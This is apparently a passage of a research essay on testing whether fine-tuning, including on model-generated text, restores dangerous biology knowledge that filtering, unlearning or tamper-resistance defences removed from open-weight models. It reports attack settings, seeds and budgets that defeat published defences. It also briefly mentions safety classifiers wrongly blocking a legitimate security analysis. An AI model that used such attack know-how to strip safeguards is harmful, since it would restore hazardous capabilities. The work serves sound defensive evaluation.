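Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and treatments, so strict controls will sometimes block legitimate work. This has already happened in cybersecurity. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed Claude models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that the company used open-weight models instead. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, partly on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers.

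Vetting takes time and favours people backed by recognised institutions. OpenAI's biodefence programme accepts academic, non-profit, government-affiliated and small-to-midsized teams with clear public-benefit goals, but a student or independent researcher may find it hard to qualify. Monitoring is a problem for hospitals and others whose data must stay on their own machines.

Withholding weights also affects safety research. Tse and colleagues point out that some studies of how models work internally require the weights, which providers do not ordinarily supply. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that open-weight models reduce the risk of an AI takeover by supporting such research outside AI companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do. It also acknowledges that the same access could help outside researchers make AI systems more capable.

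## How to test whether generated text restores a capability

The obvious test is to fine-tune a filtered model on generated text about the missing subject and see whether its score on a proxy benchmark rises. A higher score would be weak evidence because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to learning the subject, most clearly in the false-document experiment mentioned earlier.

### A higher score from false text

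O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on false rewrites of biology papers, an idea Anthropic had already tried successfully on a small scale. The false documents slightly slowed fine-tuning attacks in multiple-choice tests, but in the other evaluations they raised scores more often than they lowered them. The team suspected that the models had become better at exploiting clues in the questions.

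Other figures in the same study support this explanation. The team split WMDP-Bio into the 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer options alone and the remaining 868. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Model | 405 guessable questions | 868 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Stricter filter | 49.1 | 34.7 |

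The two filtered models differ only in the last stage of pretraining, where the milder filter kept scientific documents that a classifier judged harmless. Those documents made almost no difference on the 868 questions, but the model trained on them scored nearly eight points higher on the guessable questions. Harmless scientific text apparently made the model better at guessing. This comparison uses only one training run per model, so it is suggestive at best.

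The explanation does not fit all the results, because tricks for comparing answer options should help most on multiple-choice questions, and those are the questions where the false documents did slow the attacks a little.

An evaluator can test whether a higher score comes from learned facts or test-taking tricks by training a second copy of the model on text from the same generator, in the same style, but with the facts wrong. Any gain in the second copy's score does not come from correct content.

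### Guessing from the options

The filtered models scored 40% and 41% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, below the 46% that comes from always choosing the longest answer. Either model could therefore have gained about five points by learning only to choose the longest answer.

Dropping the 405 guessable questions removes much of this problem but not all of it. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models used to find them, scored 54.67% on the full set of 1,273 questions without seeing the questions themselves. That is about 696 correct answers, of which 405 are on the dropped questions. Its score on the rest is

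(696 − 405) / 868 ≈ 34%

The same calculation gives 29% and 27% for the other two models. The filtered models scored 34% and 35% on these questions, so they may have had no relevant knowledge, even though they did better than the 25% expected from random guessing. Llama 3.3 is ten times their size and probably better at guessing, so some of the filtered models' scores could still reflect knowledge.

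The second remedy, a cloze test, has the model rate each answer separately. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each answer a, made up of n tokens, as a continuation of the question q:

score(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division by n, long answers would nearly always lose, because every extra token lowers the total. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of answers, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

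Cloze tests can mislead too, since a model may rate an answer as more likely just because its wording is common. In a cardiology test, the name of a widely prescribed drug could score higher than the name of a rare one regardless of the question. The format can also change how models compare. Google's Gemma-3 4B scored 52.4% on the 868 multiple-choice questions and the team's unfiltered model scored 43.2%, but both scored about 36% on the cloze test.

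### Overlap between the training text and the test

Text that teaches cardiology has to contain facts that a cardiology exam asks about, but it should not contain the exam itself. This distinction is hard to make with WMDP-Bio because the attack text includes papers that the question writers used, and they have not published which question came from which paper. An evaluator therefore cannot exclude those papers.

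Generated text may also contain questions and answers from WMDP. The benchmark became public in March 2024, so a generator trained on later web data may have been trained on them and could reproduce them without being asked. O'Brien and colleagues had the same concern when they looked for guessable questions, and they included Llama 3.3 partly because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023.

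Searching the generated text for strings of words from the test will find copies but miss paraphrases. A safer approach is to use new questions, written after the generator's training cutoff by people who have not seen the generated text.

### Graders that reward length or keywords

Evaluators can ask the model to write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. Another language model or a simple program usually grades these answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked two grading methods.

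Keyword counting gives an answer credit for each technical term it contains from a list drawn from a strong model's answers. In comparison grading, a language model compares the answer with several reference answers, one stage of the task at a time, and judges whether the details are accurate and the steps fit together. The reference answers need not be correct, since they only provide a fixed standard.

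Human experts judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more effective. Comparison grading agreed with them on 88% of pairs, keyword counting on 75%, and always choosing the longer answer on 72%. The difference between the last two methods is only about four pairs, which could easily be chance.

The team then had GPT-4.1 plant realistic mistakes in good answers, for instance by putting steps in the wrong order. Comparison grading lowered the score for 50.9% of the mistakes, and keyword counting for 10.5%. Comparison grading is better, but it still missed about half of the mistakes, and in medicine one missed mistake could be a wrong dose.

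In a third check, the graders scored about 2,000 procedures for harmless syntheses alongside answers from two models. The procedures came from a chemistry journal, and experts had checked them.

| Grading method | Journal articles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (0 to 8) | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of keywords found | about 40% | 82% | about 40% |

Keyword counting ranked the expert-checked articles level with the weakest model's output and far below Claude's, because the keywords came from strong models' answers. This bias is a particular problem when testing generated training data, because a model fine-tuned on a generator's text will pick up the generator's vocabulary. If the keyword list comes from the same generator, the score will rise even if the answers are no more accurate.

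Length can mislead in the same way, since long answers have room for more keywords and look more detailed. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore asked the models for answers of a set length and discarded any that were much too long or too short. Any comparison of human-written and generated data needs a similar control, because the models' answers in Schaffelder and Gatt's study were about three times as long as the human ones.

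### Seeds, steps and settings

Test results also depend on how the evaluator runs the attack. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who carried out the 2024 re-test of TAR mentioned earlier, also re-tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary, changing the random seed, the training software, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025) likewise found that the same attack on TAR succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. An attacker needs only one success, so the average over several seeds overstates the protection.

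Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of training. They applied six recent defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful completions at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, which measures how useful an answer is for the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 72 runs the model scored higher after fine-tuning than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

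The count of 72 out of 72 overstates how uniformly weak the defences were, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. The VAA defence kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model scored only 42.5% on general questions before any attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. Each run used a single seed. The attacker trained repeatedly on the same 9,000 examples, so the experiment tests longer training rather than more data.

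*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for the attacker's best settings instead of fixing them. It tested 21 models against nine attacks and, for nearly all the attacks, tried 40 combinations of settings on each model. From these it kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. All 21 models, including five with published defences, then scored above 0.74 for harmfulness.

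Without the limit on lost capability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after one attack had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and its answers would have been of little use. Poor answers can also make a small model look resistant. After the malicious attacks, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one, but it scored lower for harmfulness, mainly because its answers were worse.

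A defence tested only against a small attack budget can look much more effective than it is. The clearest case is Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful update achieves less. Hossain and colleagues tuned it against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, it cut harmfulness after that attack eightfold, from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, every version they tried still scored 0.82 or higher.

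The choice of grader can also change the result. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.85 after malicious attacks, both with and without a defence called CRL. When the judge was a smaller model trained to imitate such judgements, the average was 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without it.

### When a broken model looks safe

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a single score that covers the whole attack. At each checkpoint t they measure accuracy on WMDP-Bio, w(t), and average accuracy on three general tests, c(t). They then add up the product of safety and capability over the T steps of the attack:

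TRI = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − w(t)) · c(t) dt

A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails gets a better score than one that fails at step 50, although a test at the end would rate them the same. Multiplying safety by capability also penalises a defence that keeps the model safe by ruining its capability. TAR came last of eleven models for that reason, with average safety of 0.917 and average capability of 0.144.

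A safety of 0.917 means that the model got about 8% of the biology questions right, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. It probably failed to give a usable answer to most of them, and the scoring counted each failure as safety. Hossain and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the published TAR model, which wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro answers. The scoring program could not recognise such answers as correct. When a language model graded the answers by meaning, TAR's score rose from 18% to 24%. The answer format had therefore exaggerated the damage but did not account for all of it, since the other defended models scored 40% or more.

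Another drawback of the combined score is that it depends on how much biology a model knows, not how much it regains, so a model that never knew much can score well without any safeguard. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no tamper defence, ranked first. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its synthetic training data may have had an effect like filtering. They also used the ordinary multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, with all its shortcuts, and only 100 questions per benchmark, which gives a standard error of five percentage points at a score near 50%.

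### The datasets in TamperBench

TamperBench is the broadest of these comparisons, but it has little bearing on generated domain text. Its main harmful dataset consists of 1,350 requests and compliant answers from Safe-RLHF-Alpaca. For harmless fine-tuning, it uses passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. One attack uses French versions of both, produced by the translation model NLLB-200. In trials on two larger models, Hossain and colleagues used 64 examples from the LAT-Harmful dataset.

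The French data is therefore machine-written, although its content comes from the English originals. Judging by the name Safe-RLHF-Alpaca, Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, may have helped write the English answers. But the benchmark does not compare answers by author, so it cannot show whether model-written answers work better or worse than human ones.

All of this data is either harmful completions or unrelated text. The published experiments test refusal-based safeguards but not filtered models, though the software could be used to test those too. The experiments show that the amount of data matters. When Hossain and colleagues raised the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, results for the strongest attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

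### An experiment with cardiology

A harmless subject such as cardiology would allow a direct test, and researchers could publish all of it. They would need three versions of one model: an unfiltered one, a filtered one that never read any cardiology, and an unlearned one made by suppressing cardiology in the unfiltered model. They would then fine-tune copies of each version on four kinds of text, with the same number of tokens in each:

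- cardiology papers and textbooks written by people
- accurate cardiology text written by a model
- text from the same generator, in the same style, with the facts deliberately wrong
- text from the same generator on an unrelated subject

That makes twelve combinations, and each needs several seeds.

The test should consist of short factual questions that the models answer in their own words. Before anyone prepares the training text, cardiologists would list several thousand facts and randomly assign half of them to a "covered" group. The accurate texts would state the covered facts and omit the others, which would mean deleting sentences from the human-written papers. The false text would give one specific wrong answer for each covered fact, so that graders could tell a planted error from an ordinary one.

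Let c₀ and c₁ be a model's scores on covered facts before and after fine-tuning, and u₀ and u₁ its scores on uncovered facts. The gain from the content of the text is

G = (c₁ − c₀) − (u₁ − u₀)

The second bracket removes improvements unrelated to the stated facts, such as better exam technique. The results below are invented percentages for the filtered model, which starts at 10 on both groups.

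| Training text | Covered facts after | Uncovered facts after | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 50 | 12 | 38 |
| Generated, accurate | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| Generated, false | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Unrelated | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, generated text is 32/38, or 84%, as effective as human-written text. Whether such a difference is meaningful depends on the number of questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 covered facts and a score of 44%, that is 1.1 points, so a six-point difference is well beyond sampling error. With 100 facts, the standard error would be five points, too large to distinguish the effects of the two texts.

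The main patterns would have different meanings.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The filtered model learns about as much from generated text as from human-written text | For this subject, a generator can replace collected text |
| The filtered model learns from human-written text but much less from generated text | Attackers would still need human-written text, or a better generator |
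| Scores rise by similar amounts after all four texts, including the false one | The test rewards something other than knowledge |
| The unlearned model regains uncovered facts and the filtered one does not | Unlearning had only hidden the knowledge |
| The filtered model also regains uncovered facts | The filter missed documents, or the model can work out those facts from others |
| The filtered model learns from neither cardiology text | The attack was too short or too weak to support a conclusion |

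If generated text does worse, the researchers should check what share of the covered facts it states correctly. If that share is 80%, a model that learned as efficiently from generated text as from human-written text would gain about 0.8 × 38, or 30 points. A gain near 30 would suggest that the generator's errors caused the shortfall, while a much smaller one would suggest that the form of the text was the problem.

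The unfiltered model serves as a reference. If a text improves it as much as it improves the filtered model, the text is probably adding facts that neither model had, or improving how they answer, and the gain provides little evidence about the filter.

Using equal token counts makes the comparison fair per token, but an attacker can keep generating text after the human-written text on a narrow subject runs out. After the equal-length comparison, researchers should keep adding generated text until its effect levels off, and report how many tokens of each kind are needed to reach the same score. They should also test text generated with and without source papers. If only the text generated with the papers restores the capability, an attacker still has to collect them.

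Two teams, Rathi and Radford and Glarou and Jaggi, have already done parts of this experiment. Both trained models without medical text and then attacked them by fine-tuning on PubMed papers. Testing generated text as well would take only more fine-tuning. But their models have at most 1.8 billion parameters and might not retain many facts from any kind of text. A larger version would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

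Cardiology is an easy subject for a generator, so if generated text did poorly there, that would be strong evidence for the scarcity view. A good result would be weaker evidence that generated text would also work for a dangerous subject.

### What a robustness claim should state

A claim that a model "resists 300 million tokens of fine-tuning" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to judge it.

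Anyone claiming that training restored a capability should state where the data came from and whether it was domain text, harmful completions or unrelated text. They should count tokens of distinct text separately from repeated passes. In the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, the largest number of distinct examples ranged from 2 to more than 54,000, so step counts alone are a poor guide to how much distinct text an attacker's model was trained on. If a model wrote the data, they should also identify that model, say whether it worked from source documents, and give the error rate in a sample of its text.

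The evaluator should also include in the claim the test format and the score that a model gets without seeing the questions. For written answers, the evaluator should report how often the grader agrees with experts and how many planted mistakes it catches.

Evaluators should report the strongest attack they tried, how many settings and seeds they searched, and how much general ability the model kept. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring both harmfulness and capability as the attack continues, and running the same attack on an undefended model. They also cite older advice from research on adversarial attacks, which is to double the attack's length and check that it does not become more successful.

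A complete claim about an imaginary filtered model might read as follows. After training on 300 million tokens of cardiology papers, half of them distinct, the model's score on 2,000 written-answer questions rose from 10% to 14%. Training on the same amount of text that a named generator wrote from memory raised it to 13%, and text the generator wrote from those papers raised it to 31%. Each score after training is the highest from 40 settings with three seeds each, among runs that kept at least 90% of the model's general exam score. The unfiltered model scored 62%. A developer who tested only with the original papers would have reported 14% instead of 31%, overstating the model's resistance.
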